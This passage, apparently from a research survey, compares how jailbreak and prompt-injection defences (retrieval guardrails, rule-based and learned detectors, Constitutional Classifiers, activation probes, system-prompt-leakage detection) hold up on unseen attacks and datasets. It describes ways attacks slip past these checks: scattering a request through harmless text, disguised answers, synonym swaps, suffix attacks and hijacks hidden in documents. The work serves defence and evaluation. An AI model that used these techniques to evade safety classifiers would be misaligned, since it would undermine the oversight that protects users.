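A guardrail that uses retrieval can fail because it retrieves the wrong past attacks or because it uses the right ones poorly. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025) separates these causes and checks whether the four retrieved examples use the same attack as the new prompt. Peng and colleagues measured only the combined effect.

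Much of the fine-tuned guardrail's lead came from the generated attacks. The average success rate across known strategies and variants fell from 12% without them to about 1.3% with 1,000 attempts per strategy. The same extra data only roughly halved the success rates against the text patterns and the embedding classifier. Without generated attacks, the reminders did better than both the fine-tuned guardrail and the text patterns, so the ranking of the methods depends on how much data the defender can produce.

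All five defences made the system refuse more harmless prompts, but the fine-tuned guardrail increased refusals only slightly. The increase may be larger on other harmless prompts, because those used for training and for measuring refusals came from the same collection of user conversations. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guardrail may partly have adapted to that collection.

### Why the variants are a mild test

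Every variant in RapidResponseBench belongs to a strategy that the defences already had examples of. The encoding strategy used two schemes in training and a third in the variant. The strategy built on many example dialogues used more of them in its variant. The benchmark therefore tests only new payloads and new variants of known techniques, which are the two weakest kinds of novelty.

Some variants are even less new than they look, because the defences learned from all six strategies at once. The variant of the rewriting strategy adds misspellings, stray characters and translated words, but the training attacks that hide requests in coding tasks already used all three. The escalation variant encodes each message, and the training data already contained both escalation and encoding. A stricter test would leave a whole strategy out of training, as Kirch and colleagues did with their probes.

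The variants were also fixed in advance, so nobody adapted them to a particular defence. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how a defence worked might find ways to exploit it.

The benchmark provides even less evidence about forecasting success. The observed jailbreaks had all succeeded, so the defences had no examples labelled as failures and could not learn to distinguish failures from successes.

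### Adding hand-written rules to learned detectors

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) tested whether explicit rules help detectors that learn from examples. The rules add points for signs that a prompt is trying to change who is in charge: 3.6 for trying to override earlier instructions, 3.1 for imitating a privileged message and 1.2 for giving the model a new role. Some combinations earn extra points, and a prompt that only discusses such attacks can lose points.

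They trained the detectors on only 694 prompts and then tested them on three other collections. One mixes harmful requests with ordinary instructions. Another mixes injections with harmless "lookalikes" that deliberately contain words typical of attacks. The third is a standard injection benchmark. The table shows the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over three training runs:

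| Detector | Harmful requests | Injections and lookalikes | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| Word frequencies + keyword flags | 27% | 5% | 8% |
| Word frequencies + keyword flags + structural rules | 29% | 6% | 10% |
| Embeddings | 41% | 10% | 24% |
| RoBERTa (a small fine-tuned language model) | 58% | 35% | 31% |
| RoBERTa + structural rules | 59% | 44% | 31% |
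| DeBERTa (another such model) | 52% | 60% | 29% |

RoBERTa with rules did best on harmful requests, and DeBERTa on the lookalike set. But DeBERTa's 60% is unreliable because its standard deviation across the three runs was 37 percentage points. Plain word frequencies had a higher mean AUROC than DeBERTa on that set (0.923 against 0.878) and varied much less.

LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector that Akinrele and Gowda didn't retrain, caught 33% of the standard injections, more than any detector in the table, but only 0.3% of the lookalike set. A defender who had tested it only on standard injections would not have seen this drop.

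Which method does best also depends on the measure. On the standard injections, embeddings combined with rules had the best macro-F1, which balances errors on attacks and harmless prompts at a single threshold. At a false positive rate of 5%, the combination caught only 24% of the attacks, the same share as embeddings alone.

The biggest change in the table comes from the keyword flags, which mark explicit attack phrases such as references to a system prompt. Adding them to the word-frequency detector cut its recall on the lookalike set from 54% to 5%. Adding the structural rules then raised recall by only one percentage point. The flags probably made the detector rely too much on words that are common in attacks, which the harmless lookalikes also contain.

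On the harmful requests, the flags raised the word-frequency detector's AUROC from 0.673 to 0.739, and adding the structural rules barely changed it (0.737). In both cases, crude keywords had a large effect and the more elaborate rules had little. Adding rules to RoBERTa raised recall on the lookalike set from 35% to 44% but lowered AUROC from 0.834 to 0.762, so the benefit depends on how many false alarms a defender will accept.

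*Detection Method for Prompt Injection by Integrating Pre-trained Model and Heuristic Feature* (Ji, Li and Mao, 2025) found a more consistent benefit from adding rules. It gave a DeBERTa detector ten extra yes-or-no features, eight for words associated with particular attacks and two for sentence structures. On the external deepset dataset, the share of attacks caught rose from 78% to 84%, and the share of flags that were real attacks rose from 92% to 97%. The reported rates imply that the dataset has about 154 attacks, so the rules helped catch roughly ten more.

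On test data from the same source as the training data, the rules raised recall from 93% to 99%, but the share of flags that were real attacks fell slightly. The training data included pairs of prompts that share a pattern, one an attack and the other harmless. This may be why the rules didn't backfire as the keyword flags did, but Ji and colleagues didn't test the detector on lookalikes.

### Adding stored attacks to rules

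*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) starts with text patterns and adds a case-based detector that compares each input with 187 stored attack sequences. Munirathinam derived these sequences from the patterns, so both methods rely on much the same information about past attacks and differ mainly in how they use it.

The comparison adapts a method that biologists use to find related stretches of DNA or protein. It looks for the best match between part of the input and a stored sequence. Each identical word adds 3 points, each listed synonym adds 2, and each mismatch or extra word subtracts 1.

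For example, suppose the stored sequence is "open the red door" and the input contains "unlock the big scarlet door". If the synonym lists pair "open" with "unlock" and "red" with "scarlet", the match scores $2+3-1+2+3=9$, compared with 12 for an exact copy. A text pattern written for the original wording would miss this version.

The results on four public datasets show when this helps:

| Dataset | Attacks caught by patterns | With stored attacks added | False alarms from patterns | With stored attacks added |
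|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 14 of 60 | 0 of 56 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject (harmless lookalikes) | – | – | 3 of 339 | 13 of 339 |
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | – | – |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 11 of 97 | 14 of 97 |

Stored attacks helped a lot on deepset, where most attacks are reworded. They made almost no difference on LLMail-Inject, where most attacks use the direct wording that the patterns describe. Looser matching caused ten more false alarms on harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Akinrele and Gowda used the same harmless prompts, so attack-like vocabulary caused false alarms for both rules and similarity.

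Munirathinam also ran the patterns alone on 8,276 attacks from three other benchmarks. On average, they caught about 92% of attacks that openly override instructions and 99% of attempts to steal data, but only 37% of subtler indirect injections. The rate for these subtler attacks ranged from 12% to 75% across benchmarks. They often look like ordinary task requests, so they may contain no distinctive wording for a pattern to match.

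Similarity methods have the same weakness if an attacker knows how the defender measures similarity. The stored-attack detector caught 19 of 20 attacks in their usual wording. When Munirathinam replaced the key words with synonyms missing from the lists, the detector caught none. The new versions were still similar in meaning, but the measure couldn't detect that similarity.

Using several kinds of detector together can help. Munirathinam's toolkit also includes a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. It had helped achieve a perfect score on documents that Munirathinam designed with it in mind, but on its own it caught none of 30 new documents with hidden injections. The patterns, stored attacks and style detector together caught 22 of the 30. Munirathinam tested these combinations on small samples, so the results are better evidence that detectors can fail on different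 inputs than of how often a combined system would work.

### Classifiers trained from a written list

A rule can also describe what to block without describing any attack. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. For chemical weapons, for example, the list forbids content on acquiring restricted chemicals but permits explanations of high-school chemistry.

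A language model without safety training turns this list into training data by writing requests and answers for each category. The team then translates and paraphrases the examples and applies known jailbreak techniques to them. Another model generates further attacks from descriptions of known techniques. The team uses all of these examples to fine-tune two guardrails, one that reads the user's input and one that reads the answer as the target model writes it.

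The rules determine which examples count as harmful, but the classifiers learn from examples. The list covers payloads, and the rewriting covers exploits. This could help with new attacks, because an unfamiliar exploit often carries a familiar payload. If the exploit works, the answer will usually contain forbidden content that the output classifier can recognise regardless of which exploit produced it.

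To test this, Sharma's team collected 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques or text changes not included in the rewriting step for the training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of them by itself and 95% with classifiers, which raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The test includes new exploits but no new kinds of payload, since all the requests concerned chemical weapons, which the list covers. The team also seems to have set the classifiers' thresholds using the larger collection that contained these attempts, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

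The output classifier did better on the held-out attempts than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues give two likely reasons. The new techniques change the input, so they aren't necessarily new to a classifier that reads only answers. They also tended to make the target model write worse answers, which may have looked more suspicious.

The same study roughly compares its fine-tuned classifiers with learning from a few cases. The classifiers were more robust than a Claude model prompted to act as a classifier, whether or not the prompt included 32 training examples. The examples were apparently the same for every input, so this didn't test retrieving similar attacks. In preliminary experiments, the team had also fine-tuned models directly on successful attacks, but the training didn't carry over reliably to new settings, such as from text to code. This was one reason the team chose classifiers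 instead.

Human attackers are a harder test because they can invent techniques in response to the defence. In a bounty programme for an earlier prototype, about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No submitted jailbreak got answers to all ten that were at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result doesn't show how well a usable version would resist jailbreaks.

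*Constitutional Classifiers++*, the 2026 successor, includes tests of versions with far fewer refusals. A "high-risk vulnerability" here is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
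| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the oldest system worked on all eight questions. The team identified two general ways around the system. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless-looking text, or have the model give a disguised answer that made sense only alongside the question.

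The team roughly halved the rate of vulnerabilities by reusing the input classifier to read the question and answer together, without any special training for this role. This suggests that the old system failed mainly because each classifier saw only half of the exchange, and less because of the list of forbidden content. Part of the improvement could also come from the reused classifier being larger than the output classifier it replaced.

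The counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and bounty rules also changed partway through the series. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort. A low rate among bounty hunters is therefore a poor predictor of what a determined expert can do.

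An attack that gets past a classifier may still not get useful help from the model, so predicting whether it gets through is only part of predicting whether it will succeed. Two scattering and disguising attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other.

### Results by method

This table lists Akinrele and Gowda's recall at a 5% false positive rate, in the same order as their three test sets above.

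| Method | Type | Novelty tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest attacks shown to a guardrail (Peng and colleagues) | Cases | New requests and variants of known strategies | Smaller loss on variants than patterns or embeddings |
| Embedding classifier (Peng and colleagues) | Cases | Same | Among the largest losses on variants |
| Generated text patterns (Peng and colleagues) | Rules | Same | Success cut more than 15-fold on known strategies; large loss on variants |
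| Fine-tuned guardrail (Peng and colleagues) | Both | Same | Success cut more than 240-fold on known strategies and 15-fold on variants |
| Flags and structural rules added to word frequencies (Akinrele and Gowda) | Both | New datasets | Recall from 28% to 29%, 54% to 6% and 15% to 10% |
| Structural rules added to RoBERTa (Akinrele and Gowda) | Both | New datasets | Recall from 58% to 59%, 35% to 44% and unchanged at 31% |
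| Rule features added to DeBERTa (Ji and colleagues) | Both | New dataset | Recall from 78% to 84% on deepset |
| Text patterns alone (Munirathinam) | Rules | New datasets | 1 of 60 attacks caught on deepset; 3 of 339 false alarms on lookalikes |
| Stored attacks added to patterns (Munirathinam) | Both | New datasets | 14 of 60 caught; 13 of 339 false alarms |
| Classifiers trained from a written list (Sharma and colleagues) | Rule-led | New techniques, familiar kinds of request | 95% of attempts blocked, against 14% without classifiers |
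| Final successor system (*Constitutional Classifiers++*) | Rule-led | People searching for new techniques | One high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts |

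## Tests that hold out whole datasets

Akinrele and Gowda's detectors did much better on some unfamiliar datasets than on others, so a test on a single new dataset can easily mislead. A more thorough test holds out each dataset in turn. Researchers have mostly used this test on detectors that distinguish attacks from harmless prompts. Kirch and colleagues' test on held-out attack methods is still the closest equivalent for predicting whether an attack will succeed.

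### Why a random split is too easy

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 public datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, direct and indirect injections, and attempts to extract a secret password. The harmless ones include office emails and everyday instructions. For testing, Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, leaving 17.

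The usual test on such a collection is five-fold cross-validation:

1. Mix all the prompts together and divide them at random into five parts.
2. Train a classifier on four parts and test it on the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has been the test set once.

With this method, nearly every test prompt has thousands of neighbours from its own dataset in the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this:

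1. Set one whole dataset aside.
2. Train a classifier on the other 16.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat for all 17 datasets and combine the results.

Each dataset has its own formatting, length and style. For example, an email archive has subject lines, and a set of agent attacks has tool descriptions. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can label every prompt in these eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from.

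Suppose a classifier always identifies which dataset a prompt came from and scores the prompt only by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset. Judging by the sizes of the datasets in Fomin's collection, it would be right about 90% of the time on a random split and have an AUROC of about 0.97, without any ability to recognise an attack. It would have no basis for scoring prompts from a held-out dataset.

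### How much performance falls

Fomin trained probes, mostly logistic regressions, on the activations of four main models. These are the AUROCs for telling malicious prompts from harmless ones:

| Model | Random split | Whole datasets held out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

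The held-out figures pool the scores of 17 classifiers, each trained on different data. A score of 0.3 from one may not mean the same as 0.3 from another, so some of the drop could come from mixing scales. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell. Six datasets have an official test set, which allows a comparison on Llama-3.1-8B between a classifier that has seen the dataset's training portion and one that has seen none of it:

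| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use somewhat different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little. The large ones are hard to dismiss.

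Knowing what kind of attack a dataset contains doesn't help much in predicting how well the classifier will do on it. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, mostly without an exploit, but the held-out classifier caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. Detection also depends on the model. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool responses, the Llama probe caught 99% and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

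A held-out dataset can belong to the same family as one in the training data. When Fomin held out AdvBench, HarmBench was still in the training data, and vice versa. In a stricter test, Fomin held out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on the two sets of harmful requests fell from 71% to 45%, but it barely changed for jailbreaks and indirect injections. Some of the success on held-out datasets therefore depends on having a similar dataset in training, as one would expect if prediction works mainly by similarity.

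### A milder result

An earlier study found a much smaller drop. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small language models on 18 datasets and tested them on nine others. The AUROC of their best detector, a DeBERTa model, fell from 0.996 to 0.976, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 96% to 91%.

The detector's precision, the share of flags that were real attacks, fell from 98% to 53%. Most of the drop came from attacks being rarer in the second test set, where they made up 3.5% of examples, compared with 16% in the first. If attacks had been as common in the second set as in the first, precision would have been about 86%. The detector also raised false alarms more often, with a false positive rate, calculated from the reported figures, that rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%.

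The two studies differ in too many ways to identify why one drop is so much larger. Zizzo and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, while Fomin trained only a small classifier on activations. Zizzo's held-out attacks were mainly role-play jailbreaks and harmful requests, which probably resemble the training data more than Fomin's injections in emails and code do. There were also only 376 of them, all from one fixed choice of datasets. A different choice could have given a different result, which is the reason to hold out each dataset in turn.

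### Finding the shortcuts

The dataset a prompt came from can usually be identified from the model's activations, so classifiers could rely on recognising it. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, ideally one per concept. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time.

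This shows that a classifier could use the source, and the next question is whether the attack classifiers did. Fomin examined how the weight of each feature changes when one dataset is missing from training. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ with all datasets in training, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

For example, take two features with the same weight and only three datasets:

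| Feature | All datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to override instructions | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8/2.0 = 0.90 |
| A formatting quirk of dataset C | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.1/2.0 = 0.05 |

The first feature keeps nearly all of its weight whichever dataset is left out, but the second keeps almost none without C, so its apparent connection with attacks came from that one dataset. Fomin calls a feature a *shortcut* if its retention is 0.5 or less. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

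Some shortcuts are easy to spot because they are about equally common in malicious and harmless prompts. But six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious prompts, so they looked like good signs of an attack until the dataset behind them was held out.

Low retention means that a feature depends on one dataset, either because the feature is a quirk of that dataset or because it detects a real attack technique that is rare in the others. For example, suppose only one dataset contains injections hidden in tool responses, and a feature correctly detects them. Training without that dataset gives the feature little weight, so its retention is low.

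### The cause of the drop is not settled

Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier and tested it again on held-out datasets. The mean AUROC over the mixed datasets barely changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866, though it should have risen if the shortcuts caused the drop. Fomin suggests other features made up for the missing ones, and doesn't claim the shortcuts cause the drop.

Seven standard remedies also failed. Three changed how much each dataset or category counts in training, and a fourth balanced the classes. Another penalised the classifier during training for carrying information about the source. The best of the seven, deleting shortcut features on Gemma, improved the overall result by 0.7 points.

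Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identify the source and removed them. Overall performance fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02. Accuracy on single datasets changed much more, rising by 21 points on LLMail, a set of email injections, and falling by 34 points on InjecAgent. The directions that identify a source therefore seem to overlap with those that identify an attack, so one can't simply remove the first and keep the second.

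At least part of the drop may instead come from techniques that appear in the held-out dataset but not in the training data. Reweighting or deletion can't supply examples of them. The fall from 71% to 45% on harmful requests suggests this explanation, since the only change was to remove the data most closely related to the test data from training. Separating the two explanations would require several datasets that share a technique but differ in source, and others that share a source but differ in technique. Fomin's collection wasn't built for this, and comparing a random split with held-out datasets changes both source and technique at once.

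### A method that only measures distance

Fomin also tested a method that comes close to pure case-based prediction. It separately averages the activations of all malicious training prompts and all harmless ones, then classifies a new prompt by which average is closer, after adjusting for how much the activations vary. On held-out datasets it was 76.0% accurate, 5.8 points below logistic regression.

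The distance method did much worse than logistic regression on indirect injections. In BIPIA, a collection of injections in emails, tables and code, it correctly classified 32% of the attacks and harmless items, compared with 63% for logistic regression. On LLMail it caught 34% of attacks, compared with 71%. When a malicious instruction appears in an otherwise ordinary email, most of the text is harmless, so the whole prompt may well be closer to the harmless average.

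But the distance method did better on password extraction and AdvBench, and it raised fewer false alarms on all five harmless datasets. It wrongly flagged 7% of the Enron emails, compared with 17% for the other method. Both methods used a fixed cutoff, so the distance method's results may partly reflect a stricter threshold for flagging rather than worse ranking. An AUROC would show whether this is so, but Fomin reports only accuracy for the distance method.

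Zizzo and colleagues' benchmark includes another similarity method, a detector from the open-source toolkit LangKit that compares a prompt's embedding with embeddings of known jailbreaks. On the nine held-out datasets, its AUROC was 0.954, not far below the fine-tuned DeBERTa model's 0.976, but it caught only 65% of attacks at its usual threshold. LangKit's developers don't disclose which jailbreaks it stores, so some of the test attacks could be among them.

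### What probes learn instead of harm

*False Sense of Security*, a controlled study by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), gives more direct evidence that probes can learn the wrong thing. The researchers trained each probe on one harmless dataset and one malicious one. Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same two datasets. On AdvBench and HarmBench, two malicious datasets not used in training, the probes caught between 0% and 43% of the requests, depending on the model and the training data.

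The drop is larger than Fomin's, probably because Wang's training data was so narrow. On the same Llama-3.1-8B model, Wang's probes detected at most 42% of AdvBench, while Fomin's probe, trained on 16 datasets, detected 91%. The difference was smaller on HarmBench, at 29% versus 43%.

Wang and colleagues then investigated what the probes had learned. A naive Bayes classifier that used only words and short phrases was at least 84% accurate on the original datasets, and usually above 95%, so high accuracy didn't require understanding the prompts. The probes might still have worked differently, so the team ran two further tests.

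In the first, a language model rewrote each malicious request to make it harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For instance, a question about how to build a weapon became one about how to bake. The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these new prompts as harmless and flagged the rest as malicious. The language model then reworded the harmless prompts so that they no longer followed the original sentence patterns, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The meaning had stayed the same, so the probes must have been responding largely to the form of the request.

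The second test used harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a programming question about killing a process. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these. Neural-network probes and probes on earlier layers had similar problems.

The probes could separate the training prompts by style alone. All the malicious prompts were harmful questions in a typical style, and the harmless ones were ordinary instructions in another, so style and harm always went together, like topic and technique in the four-attempt example. Adding harmless prompts in the style of attacks would break this connection, but Wang and colleagues did not train probes on such data. Their results are therefore strong evidence about probes trained in the usual way, but weaker evidence about what activations can reveal.

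When Wang and colleagues asked the same models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96% of the time on four of the original datasets. They conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes fail to use that understanding. This may be true, but they don't report how accurate the models were on the rewritten harmless prompts, where the probes failed.

Injection detectors also make errors when a prompt's form changes. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) changes the structure around a prompt, for example by wrapping it in the format of a tool's output. This mainly causes detectors to flag more harmless prompts as attacks. *PIDS-Bench* attributes these false alarms to detectors learning in training to associate certain surface forms with attacks.

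### Thresholds that fail on new data

A detector's threshold can be in the wrong place for a new dataset even if the detector still ranks attacks above harmless prompts. On Fomin's held-out datasets, the Llama probe caught 67% of indirect injections at the standard threshold, with false alarms on 6.8% of harmless prompts. With false alarms on 0.4% of harmless prompts, the probe caught 20.5% of the injections, and PromptGuard 2, the successor to Meta's PromptGuard, caught 37%.

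In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with detectors that use a model's internals. When they set thresholds on curated instructions to give 5% false positives, the main detector wrongly flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' prompts. Resetting the thresholds on real users' prompts fixed the false alarms but left some attack families almost undetected. On a Llama 3 model, the detector's AUROC for one family of suffix attacks was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of those attacks.

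Those two numbers are compatible. An AUROC of 0.918 means that attacks outrank about 92% of harmless prompts on average, but an attack must outrank 95% of them to be detected at a 5% false positive rate. If nearly all the attacks score just below that level, the detector misses nearly all of them. On a Llama 2 model, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection of the same family from 11% to 100%.

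The main detector in this study is also a good test of prediction from past cases. It stores 1,600 prompts, half of them malicious, ranks them by closeness to a new prompt, and judges the new prompt by their order. The malicious ones are plain harmful requests, so the suffix attacks are a new family to the detector. When Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of them with suffix attacks, detection on Llama 3 rose from 0.2% to 100%. Replacing the same 200 with other ordinary requests had no effect.

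However, adding relevant cases lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 79% to 73%. On a Mistral model, detection fell both for the suffix attacks, from 44% to 32%, and for the other families, from 47% to 10%. A defender who adds a new attack to the record therefore has to retest the old ones.

Stored cases can contain shortcuts too. On Llama 2, three malformed entries among the stored malicious prompts often ranked close to the suffix attacks, for a reason unrelated to what the attacks were trying to do. Across 50 random selections of stored prompts, the detector ranked those attacks better when the selection included more of the malformed entries.

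### Confident and wrong

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked how sure detectors are when they miss an attack. The study covers three released injection detectors: ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of PromptGuard 2. Biswas set each threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in one dataset of direct injections, then kept it fixed while the type of attack changed. "Hijack" attacks are instructions in a document that change what the model does without asking for anything harmful, such as making it reply in another language. The table shows the share of attacks missed:

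| Type of attack | ProtectAI-v2 | PromptGuard 2, larger | PromptGuard 2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 14% | 1% | 8% |
| Direct injections | 55% | 53% | 84% |
| Harmful text in a document | 65% | 22% | 90% |
| Hijacks in a document | 69% | 69% | 97% |

For the attacks that the detectors missed, the average predicted probability of an attack was never above 1%. The thresholds made this almost inevitable. They were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021, so an attack counted as missed only if it scored below 3%. Biswas presents the low averages as the main finding, since a system that trusts such a score will treat the input as safe. They do show how little a low score from these detectors means, but they aren't a discovery about misses in particular.

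A low overall calibration error can also hide poor calibration on attacks. For harmful text in documents, the larger PromptGuard model had a calibration error of 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over attacks alone, meaning that it gave real attacks an average probability of about 9% of being attacks.

The first figure is low mainly because attacks were rare. There were 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so a detector that always gave a probability of zero would have an error of $60/838\approx0.072$, which is nearly as good. The second figure doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because a detector that gave every input a probability of 7.2% would be perfectly calibrated but have an error of 0.928 on attacks alone. Together, the two figures show that a good calibration error is no evidence that a detector recognises attacks.

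Biswas also checked which attacks worked, which the other studies of held-out data mostly did not do. Two small Qwen models received the 210 document injections without any other defence, and about 41% and 43% succeeded. The attacks that a detector missed were about as likely to succeed as those it caught, so on this evidence the detectors' flags are little help in predicting success. On the larger Qwen model, 38% of the injections that ProtectAI-v2 missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it caught. For the larger PromptGuard model, the rates were 44% and 37%. The confidence intervals overlap, but they are wide enough that there could be a modest difference in either direction.

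This seems to happen partly because the detectors respond to harmful wording rather than to the presence of instructions in a document. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own and 0.07 inside a document, where they are most clearly an injection.

A general language model used as a detector failed in a different way. It usually scored hijacks above harmless documents (AUROC 0.909), but it missed 80% of the hijacks because its threshold was too high for this type of attack. It flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents, so a lower threshold would have caught many more hijacks, but a defender could only have known this by testing on hijacks first.

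### A detector that did work on held-out families

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a system prompt, the hidden instructions an operator gives a model. The researchers held out four attack families, one at a time. AdvGuard caught between 99.90% and 100% of the attacks in each unseen family, with a mean of 99.98% and no false positives.

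The four families appear very different. The first paraphrases a request repeatedly, the second searches automatically for effective queries, the third uses an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, and the fourth randomly changes existing attacks.

AdvGuard's final classifier can't detect most of these differences. The system links each query to the most similar earlier query in the same session, if the two are similar enough, and the classifier receives only the pattern and strengths of the links, not the text. All four families produce long runs of similar queries, so they may give the classifier nearly identical input. For this classifier, they could be closer to variants of one family than to separate families, despite their different wording.

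Other results in the paper support this reading. Before the classifier, AdvGuard uses a simple statistical filter that picks out groups of queries with unusually high total similarity. The filter isn't trained on examples of attacks. In tests with ordinary conversations mixed in, adding it raised the share of attacks caught from 69%, the result for a detector that reads one query at a time, to 100%. If total similarity is enough to find all four families, detecting the fourth after training on the other three is hardly a demanding test.

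The test was also easier than leave-one-dataset-out testing because Nayan and colleagues held out attack families but split the harmless prompts at random. The classifier was therefore trained on harmless prompts from the same sources as those in the test, so the absence of false positives may not carry over to new kinds of users. In the team's tests on mixed traffic, the false positive rate was as high as 3.4%.

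The attack traces may also be unrealistic. Some of the attacks search for good queries on the attacker's own copy of a model. Nayan and colleagues sent all the queries from that search to the defended system, which gave AdvGuard a long series of queries to detect. In a real attack, the defended system would not receive the queries from that search.

One could check how new the families are by training a classifier, similar to Fomin's source classifier, to name the attack family from AdvGuard's patterns of links. If it did no better than guessing, the families would be effectively the same for AdvGuard, and 99.98% would measure performance on familiar attacks. That would still be useful to a defender, because repeated similar queries might be a reliable sign of this kind of attack whatever the technique. But an attack that needs only one query wouldn't produce this pattern, and none of the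 held-out families tests that case.

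## Whether an attack that worked on one model works on another

AdvGuard's test kept the defended system fixed and changed the attacks. A defender may also need to predict whether recorded attacks will work on a new model. For example, an operator who switches to another developer's model might want to know which attacks still work before rerunning them all. To predict this from past cases, the operator has to compare models as well as prompts.

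### Measuring how alike two models are

Angell and colleagues studied 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model, or about two million in all.

They measured the similarity of two models without using any of these attacks. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations at the last token, about four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found its neighbours, the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. Two models are similar by this measure if prompts have mostly the same neighbours in both.

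Here is a small example with four prompts and one neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
| Soup recipe | Cake recipe | Cake recipe |
| Poem | Song | Song |
| Song | Poem | Cake recipe |

Each row gives one link per model. If $G_A$ and $G_B$ are the two sets of links, the similarity is

$$\frac{|G_A\cap G_B|}{|G_A\cup G_B|}=\frac{3}{5}=0.6,$$

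because three links appear in both models and there are five different links in total.

With 100 neighbours per prompt, a similarity of 0.5 means the two models share about 67 of those neighbours on average. Two models with unrelated activations would share about one. Angell and colleagues rarely saw a similarity above 0.5.

Rotating or rescaling a model's activations doesn't change the measure, because it depends only on the list of neighbours. Using harmless prompts also keeps the measure separate from whatever makes a model refuse.

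### Similar models share weaknesses

For each pair of models, Angell and colleagues tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (its mean score) predicted its success on the other (based on its maximum score). They calculated the AUROC in each direction and averaged the two.

Transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was sometimes strong between dissimilar ones. High similarity is therefore a good reason to expect that strong attacks on one model will work on the other, but low similarity doesn't rule out transfer.

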